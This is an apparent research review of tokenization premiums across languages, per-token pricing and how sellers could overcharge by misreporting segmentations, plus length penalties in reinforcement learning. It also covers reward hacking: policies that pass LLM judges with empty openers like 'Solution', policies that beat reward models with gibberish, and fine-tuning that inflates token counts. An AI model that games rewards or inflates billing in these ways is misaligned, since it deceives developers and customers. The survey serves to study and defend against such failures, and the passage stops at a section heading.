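In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) translated 120 short texts about fixing Python programs, using five target languages. Bengali took 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, and about 4.5 times as many with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral 7B. At a ratio of 1.56, a model that can process 128,000 tokens at once can fit only as much Bengali text as would take about 82,000 tokens in English.

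These figures probably understate the premium for ordinary Bengali, because the translations keep error names and code in English, as Bengali programmers do. The GPT-4o premium averaged 1.50 across the longest texts and 1.79 across those of them almost entirely in Bengali script.

*Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) compared 31 languages and seven tokenizers on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The table shows some of the premiums.

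| Language | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.72 | 1.67 | 1.65 | 1.54 | 1.28 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.52 | 1.70 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.13 |
| Swahili | 2.02 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.42 |
| Guarani | 2.49 | 2.53 | 2.39 | 2.37 | 2.11 |
| Hindi | 5.54 | 5.41 | 5.15 | 2.97 | 1.53 |
| Bengali | 5.38 | 6.11 | 5.32 | 2.09 | 1.69 |
| Amharic | 8.30 | 9.99 | 3.83 | 7.69 | 6.76 |

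Câmara runs a company that develops language models and argues for local alternatives to American and Chinese ones. But the counts come from public texts and tokenizers, so others can check them.

Other counts mostly agree. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Churchill and Skiena found premiums of 1.72 for Bengali and 5.91 for Amharic. Vietnamese is an exception. With the same tokenizer, Câmara reports 3.56, while Churchill and Skiena report 1.50. The likely cause is that Vietnamese text can store an accented letter as one character or as a letter followed by separate accents, which takes more tokens. Qwen2.5's tokenizer recombines letters and accents before it splits the text, which would explain why its Vietnamese premium in Câmara's table is only 1.47. If so, part of the 3.56 premium comes from how the accents were stored rather than from the language itself.

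Serval's counts cover several tokenizers that were in use in 2026. Khmer had a premium of 14.3 with Mistral's Tekken but 2.4 with Google's Gemma 3. Serval also found that the tokenizer shared by recent Claude models splits all text more finely. It split the English news sentences into about 84,000 tokens, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 for the others. Different companies' prices per token are therefore not directly comparable, even for customers who only use English.

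### Where premiums come from

Churchill and Skiena point out that English usually dominates the text developers use to build tokenizers, so most of the vocabulary goes to English words and parts of words.

Serval tested this by building tokenizers that differed only in how much of their training text was French. The premium fell from about 1.82 with no French to 1.17 with 25% French. Raising the share from 25% to 75% cut French token counts by only another 2.3% and increased English counts by 3.8%. Câmara's comparison includes a tokenizer built for Portuguese, which needs only 0.64 times as many tokens for a Portuguese text as for the English version.

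A language's share of the training text only partly explains how many tokens it needs. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) built about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each from text in a single language. Even with equal amounts of training text and equal vocabulary sizes, some languages needed far more tokens than others for the same content.

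Token counts differ between languages partly because most tokenizers never merge across a space. A language that spreads its content over many short words needs at least one token for each word, even in common phrases. When Arnett and colleagues allowed merges across spaces, the differences between languages shrank considerably. Choosing a separate vocabulary size for each language also reduced them.

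Their results also show why correlations are a poor guide to what causes these differences. The best single predictor of a language's token count was how closely the tokenizer's training text matched the test text. But when they retrained tokenizers for seven languages on translations of the same material, the differences in token count hardly changed.

A language written in Latin script can still have a high premium. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Yoruba, which uses Latin letters, had the highest premium of the five languages in Roy and colleagues' test, at 2.37. They suggest that its tone marks and dots under letters are rare in the tokenizer's vocabulary.

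Part of the premium comes from the translations being longer than the originals. Serval's French translations have 1.18 times as many characters as the English originals, and Tekken uses 1.11 times as many tokens per character for the French. Multiplying the two gives the premium of 1.31. Counting bytes instead of tokens does not make languages equal either, because the same content takes more bytes in some languages than in others.

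### Different counts for identical text

Chatzi and colleagues measured how much the token count varies for exactly the same text, whereas a premium compares two different texts. They asked models to translate, spell-check or rephrase short passages from Wikipedia, with 100 prompts for each task and language. They ran each prompt 100 times, changing only the random seed, and looked for pairs of answers with the same characters but different token counts.

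Every model tested except Gemini, including closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes produced the same text with different token counts, and therefore at different prices. One German sentence about a river cost 7.7% more as 28 tokens than as 26. Across the German texts whose token counts varied, the gap between the cheapest and most expensive versions was up to 15%. The problem was more common in smaller languages. With one OpenAI model, at least 7% of the prompts in Turkish and Swahili produced identical answers at different prices.

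Chatzi and colleagues found that these differences can accumulate over a long text rather than average out. In longer German translations, a model that had written a word in non-canonical tokens typically used the same tokens when the word came up again. A policy in training could do the same, and then one unusual choice early in a response would change the token count several times. Their remedy, canonical generation, restricts the model to canonical segmentations.

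### Sellers who charge by the token

In these experiments the variation came from the model's random sampling, but a dishonest seller could also invent it, because customers usually see only the text and the number of tokens on the bill. Artola Velasco and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens (Dam and ascus) while the seller reports four (Da, ma, s and cus), so the customer pays twice as much for the same word.

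Their theorem identifies the prices that give a seller no reason to do this. It assumes that the price of an answer is the sum of the prices of its tokens. Such a pricing rule removes the incentive if and only if the price of every token sequence s is

r(s) = the sum, over every character c, of (number of times c occurs in the text) × r(c)

where r(c) is the price of one character.

If two segmentations of the same text had different prices, the seller could earn more by reporting the more expensive one whenever the model produced the cheaper one. The price must therefore depend only on the text. Single characters are also tokens, so "The" as one token must cost the same as "T", "h" and "e" as three. Likewise, the price of every token must be the sum of the prices of its characters. A flat price per token breaks this rule if the vocabulary contains any token longer than one character.

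Sellers could also publish the probability of each token, which would let customers challenge implausible segmentations. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible segmentation is then computationally hard in general, but a seller can overcharge without finding the longest one. In their simulations with a small Llama model, a seller could overcharge by up to 11.2% when the sampling rules allowed unlikely tokens, and by 0.28% when the rules were strict. None of this is evidence that any company has overcharged customers this way.

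If sellers charged by the character, honest ones would earn less on text with few characters per token, because their computing costs depend on the number of tokens. They could set the price per character to keep their average profit margin, but the margin on individual answers would still vary. Prices would also still differ between languages, with the French news text costing 18% more than the English.

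The same reasoning applies to length penalties in training: a penalty per character would give a policy no reason to change its segmentation.

### Training a model to use more tokens

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FragToken*, show that fine-tuning can teach a model to write ordinary answers in many more tokens. An outside contractor hired to fine-tune a company's model could return one that costs far more to run, although its answers look normal. In four open models, the token count rose to 2.0 to 2.5 times the canonical count, averaged over three benchmarks, with little loss of accuracy. A more extreme version raised it to 4.1 times in one model, but average accuracy fell from 81.9% to 72.4%.

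In this deliberate attack, the training data contained the unusual segmentations from the start. The result shows that a model can learn such a habit and remain useful, but not that reinforcement learning would produce the habit without those examples.

The experiment also shows that re-segmentation can lengthen a text's token sequence much more than it can shorten it. Splitting tokens can multiply the count several times over, but only an occasional word, such as "tongueless" with Gemma's tokenizer, can be encoded in fewer tokens than the canonical count. A policy could therefore gain much more from re-segmentation under a reward that favors longer responses than under a length penalty.

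Developers have used rewards that favour longer reasoning, and at least one model exploited such a reward in ordinary training. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a Llama 3.1 8B model that was rewarded for reasoning longer on problems it got wrong. With enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard problems by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. A penalty on repeated phrases led to shorter reasoning and better results. Repetition is a simpler way to add tokens than splitting words, and it requires no unusual tokens.

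### What a length penalty does to wording

A length penalty could make a policy reason less, leave out optional words, or switch to a more compact language. The evidence is strongest for the first two.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a run in which a small Llama model received 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.005 points per token. After 50 training steps, its answers to grade-school mathematics problems had shrunk from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens on average, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward, calculated from these figures, still went up:

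before: 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147

after: 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.209

If the developer cares only about accuracy, this meets Skalse and colleagues' definition of hacking. The policy did not need to exploit the tokenizer.

A length penalty can remove useless text early in training but do harm later. In the runs described in *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026), shorter responses were at first more often correct, so the penalty and the accuracy reward mostly favored the same responses. That correlation weakened as training went on, and the policy moved from cutting redundant reasoning to reasoning too little.

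In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) tested whether a length penalty also changes the wording when the content stays the same. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model with GRPO to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Every event had a longer and a shorter correct wording, for example with or without an optional "that". They varied the strength of the length and KL penalties.

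Without a KL penalty, any length penalty led the model to choose the shorter wording almost every time, in all three training runs. With a KL penalty, the preference for the shorter wording grew more gradually. With neither penalty, some runs ended up with the shorter wording nearly always and others with the longer one, so a single run could not have shown what caused the preference.

The model also dropped "that" after "sure" and "so", although its training data contained only other constructions with an optional "that". Transfer to unrelated constructions was weaker. It occurred in one of four, the choice between two ways of expressing possession, and only without a KL penalty.

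This is good evidence that a length penalty can cause more compact wording, at least in a small model and a simple task. A penalty per word would also favour leaving out "that", so the effect is not evidence about tokenization. Clark and colleagues found that recent commercial models overuse several dense constructions that are hard for people to read, but they could not test whether length penalties were the cause. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on most of these measures, so newer models do not necessarily write more densely.

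### Magistral's penalty and its mixed languages

Switching languages would be a larger change, and the tokenizer could matter more. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 minus 0.001 per token, and takes 200 tokens in English and 900 in Bengali, a premium of 4.5. The English answer then earns 0.8 and the Bengali one 0.1. If GRPO compares two English answers with two Bengali ones, the English answers have an advantage of +1 and the Bengali ones −1. If all four are in Bengali, they earn about the same, so the premium has almost no effect on the update. The penalty can therefore favour another language only if the policy sometimes answers the same prompt in that language.

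*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, describes a model whose training had a length penalty and whose early versions mixed languages. The penalty has the same shape as the one in the TRL library but never exceeds 0.1 points. It depends on the number of tokens n, a maximum length L and a margin C below L.

| Length of the response | Penalty |
|---|---|
| n ≤ L − C | 0 |
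| L − C < n ≤ L | −0.1 × (n − L + C) / C |
| n > L | −0.1 |

A response in the required format earns 0.1 points, and a correct answer adds 0.9.

In preliminary runs without language constraints, Mistral's model often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The text was coherent, but Mistral did not want users to see it. To reduce the mixing, Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and added a reward for language consistency. A program removed formulas and code from the problem, the reasoning and the answer, then identified the language of each. If all three matched, the response received an extra 0.1 points. These changes nearly eliminated the mixing without hurting performance on reasoning tasks.

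This account doesn't show that the length penalty caused the mixing, because Mistral did not compare these runs with otherwise identical runs without the penalty. The penalty is also zero for responses well below the limit, so using a more compact language would not raise the reward for most short responses. Near the limit, a response that avoided the whole penalty by mixing languages would gain at most 0.1 points, and it would lose 0.1 once the consistency reward was in place. The hard limit might matter more, because a response that is cut off before it reaches an answer also loses the 0.9 points for correctness.

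Accuracy is also a good alternative explanation for language mixing. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, examined Chinese and English reasoning models at different stages of training and found that mixing was most common after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In a small model they followed step by step through training, responses that mixed languages were correct more often than others in the same group, so GRPO would reinforce the mixing even if the reward ignored length.

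Mixing languages helped QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on some tasks but not others. Blocking English tokens lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on mathematics problems posed in Chinese, but raised it on a set of Chinese exam questions.

Saving tokens may play a part in some switches between languages. Li and colleagues note that "undefined" is one token in QwQ's vocabulary, while two Chinese equivalents take two tokens each. But token savings don't explain the overall direction of the switching well. QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese prompts and only 0.6% of its answers to English ones, so it mostly switched into English. It builds on Qwen2.5, whose tokenizer needed about 10% fewer tokens for Chinese than for English in Câmara's comparison. If switching served to save tokens on whole passages, it should have gone mostly from English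 into Chinese.

Language mixing is common enough that other developers train against it. If a response to an English prompt contains any non-English tokens, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) scores it 10 below the lowest score in the batch. Milder remedies do not always work. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 still mixes languages despite being trained with a language-consistency reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025), a small model trained with a length-based reward still mixed languages after 200 steps, even though it was prompted to use only English. The paper attributes the mixing to the small model's multilingual starting model.

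To test this properly, researchers could train the same model several times with and without a length penalty, as Clark and colleagues did for wording, and count how often each version switches languages. Repeating the test with a penalty per character would show whether the token count is responsible.

### Whether Chinese saves tokens

A policy would learn to switch to Chinese for its compactness only if Chinese saved tokens. Whether it does for translated text depends on the tokenizer. Across the seven tokenizers in Serval's main comparison, the Chinese premium ranged from 0.95 with DeepSeek's to 1.40 with Mistral's Tekken.

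In *Mythbuster*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a popular claim that writing prompts in Chinese cuts the cost of AI programming by up to 40%. They gave three models 50 real software bugs to fix, described in either English or Chinese. The table shows the prompt tokens used per task and the share of tasks solved. The last column, calculated from their figures, divides the tokens by the success rate to account for tokens used in failed attempts.

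| Model | Tokens, Chinese relative to English | Solved in English | Solved in Chinese | Tokens per solved task, Chinese relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-2.7 | 1.28 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.09 | 36.0% | 26.1% | 1.50 |
| GLM-5 | 0.98 | 64.6% | 55.1% | 1.15 |

Chinese saved tokens for only one model, and only 2%. The study is small, and between 1 and 11 of the 50 Chinese attempts per model produced no usable result, so the differences in success rate could be partly due to chance. The token counts also depend on both the tokenizer and the number of steps a model takes. A programming agent repeatedly reads code and its own earlier steps, so taking more steps uses more tokens in any language.

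For reasoning, however, other languages can take fewer tokens than English. In *EfficientXLang*, Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra (2025) asked three open models to reason about mathematics problems in seven languages other than English. DeepSeek-R1 used 21% fewer tokens in Chinese and 44% fewer in Korean than in English. Most of this reduction probably came from shorter reasoning, because the reasoning was still shorter after GPT-4o translated it into English. The Hindi results also suggest this. DeepSeek's tokenizer needs nearly three times as many tokens for Hindi prose as for English, yet R1 used 8% fewer tokens when it reasoned in Hindi. Formulas take the same number of tokens in every language, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

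The shorter reasoning was sometimes worse. On the hardest set of problems, the chance that at least one of four attempts was both correct and in the requested language was, in relative terms, 5% lower in Chinese than in English and 25% lower in Korean.

Classical Chinese is even more compact than the modern language. Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does the Linguistic Register of Thinking Matter?*, rewrote 10,000 examples of modern Chinese reasoning in the classical style and fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on them. For comparison, they trained the same model on concise modern Chinese versions of the same examples. The table shows accuracy on Chinese exam questions under two limits on response length.

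| Model | Limit of 1,024 tokens | Limit of 6,144 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.4% | 58.8% |
| Concise modern Chinese | 52.2% | 53.4% |
| Classical Chinese | 52.9% | 55.6% |

Under the tighter limit, the original model usually ran out of tokens before it answered. Both compact versions avoided this, but lost some accuracy when the limit was looser. The concise modern version used fewer tokens than the classical one, so a length penalty would not necessarily favour the classical style. Here too, the researchers chose the style rather than letting the model discover it through a reward.

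Changing the penalty from tokens to characters would remove the incentive to re-segment, but it could make switching to Chinese more attractive. Ren and colleagues cite an informal count with GPT-4o's tokenizer of about 1.33 characters per token in Chinese and 4.75 in English. Together with Serval's Chinese premium of 1.26 for that tokenizer, these figures imply that a Chinese text has roughly a third as many characters as its English equivalent. Answering in Chinese could therefore cut a policy's length penalty by about two-thirds if the penalty is per character, but would raise it by about a quarter if the penalty is per token.

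## Policies trained against reward models and judges

A length penalty is a formula, so anyone can calculate which responses it favours. A reward model has billions of parameters, so researchers have to find its preferences by having it score responses. They can choose the responses themselves, train a policy to attack the scorer, or train a policy in the ordinary way and see what it learns. The result is stronger evidence about ordinary training when the policy gets less help.

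### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

If answers are only one token long, researchers can test all of them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine ranked in the top twenty of RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. The models built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000 tokens each, and those built on versions of Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000.

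The rankings differed a lot. Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to words like "love" and "wonder", and the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to broken pieces of code. Models with the same base model tended to agree more. Christian and colleagues conclude that reward models inherit some quirks from their base model, which makes it more likely that they also inherit its under-trained tokens.

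Most odd tokens scored badly, but one 8-billion-parameter reward model ranked an end-of-text control token second in its whole vocabulary and three fragments of programming code in the top twenty. None of these is a sensible answer, so a reward model can overrate odd tokens. But a policy would have gained nothing by finding them, because "LOVE" scored higher.

Frequent words also tended to score higher than rare ones. This held in eight of the ten models for the "greatest thing" question, all ten when it asked for the best thing ever, and seven for the worst. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of the pattern. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was, the effect was significant in five models for "greatest" and eight for "worst", but only two for "best". Such a bias would discourage a policy from using rare tokens.

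A 3-billion-parameter model also scored variants of one word differently, giving "LOVE" 3.25, "Love" 2.67 and "love" 2.28. Under the standard preference formula, the 0.97-point gap between "LOVE" and "love" implies that about 72% of people would prefer the version in capitals. Each variant is a separate token, but the variants also look different to a reader, and the model may just give higher scores for emphasis.

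Adding a leading space is a better test, because "love" and " love" look almost the same but are different tokens. In the top rankings for two of the models, such pairs had equal scores or differed by about 0.03 points. Even this test is not conclusive, because chat software often strips spaces from the start of a message, so the model may have received the same token both times.

### Training a policy to write gibberish

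Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained policies to attack two highly rated reward models. They changed the policy's tokens before the reward model saw them. In the toy vocabulary, a policy might write "Then" as tokens 8 and 3. If a fixed table turns 8 into 6 and 3 into 4, the reward model receives "ro". The policy's output started out as fluent English, but the reward model received nonsense from the beginning. GRPO then made the policy more likely to produce tokens that turned into high-scoring nonsense.

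The researchers changed the tokens in two ways. In the first, they read a Qwen model's token IDs with Llama's vocabulary, or vice versa. In the second, they shuffled the vocabulary at random once and kept that order throughout training. The table shows the average scores on 100 test prompts and how often a response beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Responses | Llama reward model | Beat GPT-5 | Qwen reward model | Beat GPT-5 |
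|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Trained policy, other model's vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Trained policy, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The random sequences were 2,048 tokens long, the maximum length for the trained policies. Their low scores show that the reward models don't overrate all gibberish or all long responses. Shuffled text also scored poorly before training, averaging −18.15 with the Llama reward model and beating GPT-5 only about 1% of the time. During training, the policies learned to produce particular patterns that the reward model overrates.

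The random baseline cannot be used to identify those patterns. The successful responses repeated a few fragments of code and foreign words many times, whereas a random sequence rarely repeats anything. A fairer baseline would repeat randomly chosen fragments. Zhang and colleagues also cut one set of responses short to see where the score came from. The average score was only about +7 at 1,792 tokens, and the last 256 tokens raised it above +30. They attribute this increase to length, but cutting a response also removes its ending, which may itself affect the score.

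Under-trained tokens may have contributed. One published example repeats a placeholder token that Llama's vocabulary reserves for future use, so Llama probably never learned it. This token was easy to reach because the setup replaced any Qwen ID too large for Llama's vocabulary with the last Llama ID. But the shuffled version left special tokens alone and scored even higher, so the attack does not depend on that placeholder.

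The software decoded the altered tokens to text, and the reward model encoded that text with its own tokenizer. The reward model therefore received canonical tokens, so unusual segmentations did not contribute to the failure. This is a failure at step 4 of the four-step argument, in which a scorer gives strange text the wrong score.

A policy with an ordinary vocabulary would have a much harder time finding these responses, because it would have to write the gibberish itself, which a trained language model almost never does. The altered vocabulary let the policy explore nonsense while writing likely tokens.

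Zhang and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose the original model gives each token of a 2,048-token gibberish response a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the trained policy gives each a probability close to 1. The log ratios then total about 18,900. With β = 0.01, the penalty is 189 points, far more than the gibberish's 26-point lead over GPT-5. With β = 0.001, it is 19 points, and the gibberish would still score higher. The real penalty would be smaller, because the original model would give repeated tokens a higher probability as the response went on. Some developers use no KL penalty, so the altered vocabulary is the strongest reason to doubt that the same thing would happen in ordinary training.

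### Reward models that grade each step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution instead of only the whole response. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested such models from two developers, first with a search for harmful tokens and then with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The search used the reward model's gradients to find tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems. A policy in training does not have access to these gradients. Adding 100 such tokens to eight new flawed solutions raised the average score from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 0.31 to 0.92. The score from Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the score from Qwen's model fell slightly. The tokens that raised the small model's scores were mostly ordinary connecting words and formatting, not rare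 tokens.

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO, using only the process reward. When the small Skywork model provided that reward, it rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The problems may have been too hard for such a small policy, which would explain the low accuracy but not the large rise in reward.

To find out what the policy had learned, they had a language model rephrase its solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the untrained policy scored 0.246 and the trained one 0.641, but the rephrased solutions scored only 0.472. The share of the improvement that depended on wording was therefore

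(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

The other 57% was not necessarily deserved, because the rephrased solutions kept any mistakes in the reasoning. Rephrasing also changes words and tokens together, so the 43% cannot be attributed to tokenization. Before the policy was trained, the same kind of rephrasing had hardly affected the scores of ordinary solutions, changing them by 0.02 points or less on average. Training had apparently pushed the policy towards wording that the reward model was unusually sensitive to.

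Qwen's process reward model had resisted the gradient search, but it failed faster in training. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy needed no special token to get this reward; it answered every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem. The reward model is designed to detect wrong steps, so Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward. Under this rule, a solution with steps scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 gets 0.2, but a response that makes no mathematical claim has no wrong step and can score close to 1.

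### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar exploit by accident while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on questions with known answers. Their LLM judge, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, received the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and had to decide whether the response matched the reference.

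During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had stopped answering and wrote only openers, such as "Solution". On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its responses were the same two-word heading. The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses as correct.

This run had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, but it probably made little difference because the exploit is so short. If the original model wrote an empty opener once in 10,000 responses and the trained policy always does, the log ratio for the whole response is 9.2 and the penalty is about 0.09 points, while an accepted answer earns 1 point. A KL penalty is much better at discouraging long gibberish than a few ordinary words followed by an early stop.

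Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with ten empty responses: a blank space, three punctuation marks and six openers in four languages. They used five sets of questions covering mathematics and general knowledge. The table gives the share of empty responses that each judge accepted, on average and for the worst combination of response and question set.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
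| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are models trained specifically to check answers. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 32- and 72-billion-parameter judges accepted more empty answers than the 7- and 14-billion-parameter judges, which had low error rates and also judged normal answers well. Letting the judge reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts reduced the average error rate of the 72-billion-parameter model from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised that of the 7-billion-parameter model from 12.6% to 40.4%.

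### Retraining the judge

To fix the problem, Zhao and colleagues started from the 160,000 graded examples used to train Multi-sub RM. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which usually just introduces the problem. They labelled these fragments as wrong, added them to the original examples and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set. None of the ten test responses appeared among the new examples.

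The repaired 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case. The 32-billion-parameter version accepted 0.8% and 5.4%. The smaller judge agreed with human graders about as well as Multi-sub RM did, so its low acceptance rates did not come from rejecting everything.

The added examples account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and learned from only the original 160,000 examples, had already cut the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The 20,000 new examples mainly reduced the worst case, from 11.5% to 2.9%. The worst case matters in training because a policy can exploit a single response that fools the judge. However, these tests used fixed responses, and a policy trained against the repaired judge might find others.

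### Empty text or badly read tokens

The judge's mistake in Zhao and colleagues' run does not look like a tokenization failure. The openers are words that appear often in any large model's training data, and the judge received them as text and tokenized them itself. Openers with the same meaning in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish also fooled several judges, despite having different tokens. So did some phrases the researchers picked for their similar meaning.

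More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's prompt but kept the reference answer and the empty response. On grade-school mathematics, the largest Qwen2.5 judge accepted 87.6% of the empty responses with the question and none without it. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The response text was the same in both conditions, so its tokenization cannot explain the drop on mathematics. The researchers suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's.

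*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic scoring, describes an experiment in which five of ten training runs against an LLM judge collapsed, mostly to completely empty outputs, which have no tokens to split in an unusual way.

The exploit resembles a tokenization exploit in that both give the scorer input that was rare in its training data. Adding such examples to the training data helped here and might also help with odd tokens. But the judge would still accept "Solution" as an answer even if every system tokenized text identically.

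### Which flaws a policy finds

A judge's error rate on fixed responses does not determine whether a policy will exploit it, because the policy also has to produce the response. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether combining the two predicts what happens in training. They studied 14 kinds of empty or meaningless response and defined the exposure of each as

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses of this kind × share of these that the judge accepts

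With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 3.1 rewarded responses per step.

Their policy, a small Qwen2.5 model, hardly ever wrote such responses by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 responses belonged to any of the 14 kinds, and runs that started from an untouched policy showed no exploitation in 300 steps. To study exploitation, the researchers had to add the patterns to the policy's fine-tuning data. After they did, 12 of 33 runs led to exploitation. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

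Exploitation also happened only on hard problems. An accepted empty response gets a larger advantage when the rest of its group fails. Its advantage is +2.6 if it is the only one of eight responses to pass, but +0.6 if five correct answers also pass.

The same calculation suggests that rare tokens and rare segmentations are unlikely targets. A response type that occurs once in 10,000 responses has an exposure of at most 0.026 in this setup. In the main runs, the first pattern exploited always had an exposure of at least 1.92, and the exploited patterns had collected at least 234 rewarded responses beforehand. Collecting 234 at 0.026 per step would take about 9,000 steps if the rate stayed constant. A larger training run could reach that number sooner because it samples more responses, and so could a policy that often writes code, where unusual segmentations are more common.

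Zhao and colleagues' policy needed no such help. One likely reason is that normal solutions begin with an opener, so the policy only had to stop early, not discover an unfamiliar string. The judge also accepted some openers about 90% of the time.

The scorer's error must also be reliable for a policy to learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues with a scorer built to accept any answer containing a certain ordinary word. The policy learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in a clean run. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. A policy would probably also fail to exploit an under-trained token whose effect on the score varies between prompts.

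### Newer judges

Some newer judges rarely accept empty responses. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of the 14 patterns that Lyu and colleagues tested. A judge does not need to be large to reject these patterns. xVerify, a specialised judge with half a billion parameters, accepted each one on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy trained against xVerify exploited it.

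A judge that is more accurate on normal answers can still be easier to exploit. A judge fine-tuned from a small DeepSeek model was correct 97.9% of the time, against 93.3% for the original, but it accepted one punctuation mark as an answer on 63% of problems, against 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

Other recent scorers still accept some responses that contain no final answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested a generative reward model on responses deliberately written without one. The model accepted 15.1% of them on its own, and 11.5% when a fixed program checked part of the response.

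Judges that reason before they grade also resist exploitation better, but they don't prevent it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against small Qwen3 judges all ended up scoring very high with those judges. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the same policies independently. Its scores for policies trained against non-reasoning judges fell very low. Its scores for policies trained against reasoning judges peaked higher but still fell as training went on, though by less.

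## Re-encoding of text inside reinforcement learning pipelines

Training can go wrong even if every reward is correct. Some pipelines store the policy's responses as text and tokenize the text again before the update. The update may then apply to different tokens from the ones the policy generated.

Suppose the policy opens an answer with "T" and "he", tokens 0 and 7 in the toy vocabulary. The trainer receives only the text and encodes "The" as token 8. This doesn't affect the reward, because the text is the same. But the update makes token 8 more likely if the answer scored well and less likely if it scored badly, even though the policy never produced that token.

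The change also affects later tokens. The trainer computes the probability of the second word as if it followed the single token "The", although the policy chose it after the tokens "T" and "he".

vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post about software for running language models, calls this problem retokenization drift. Developers often correct for differences between the policy that wrote a response and the policy they are updating by weighting each token by the ratio of its two probabilities. The post points out that this cannot correct the drift. The ratio needs the same token on both sides, and the two sequences may not even have the same length.

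### Where the IDs can change in an agent's run

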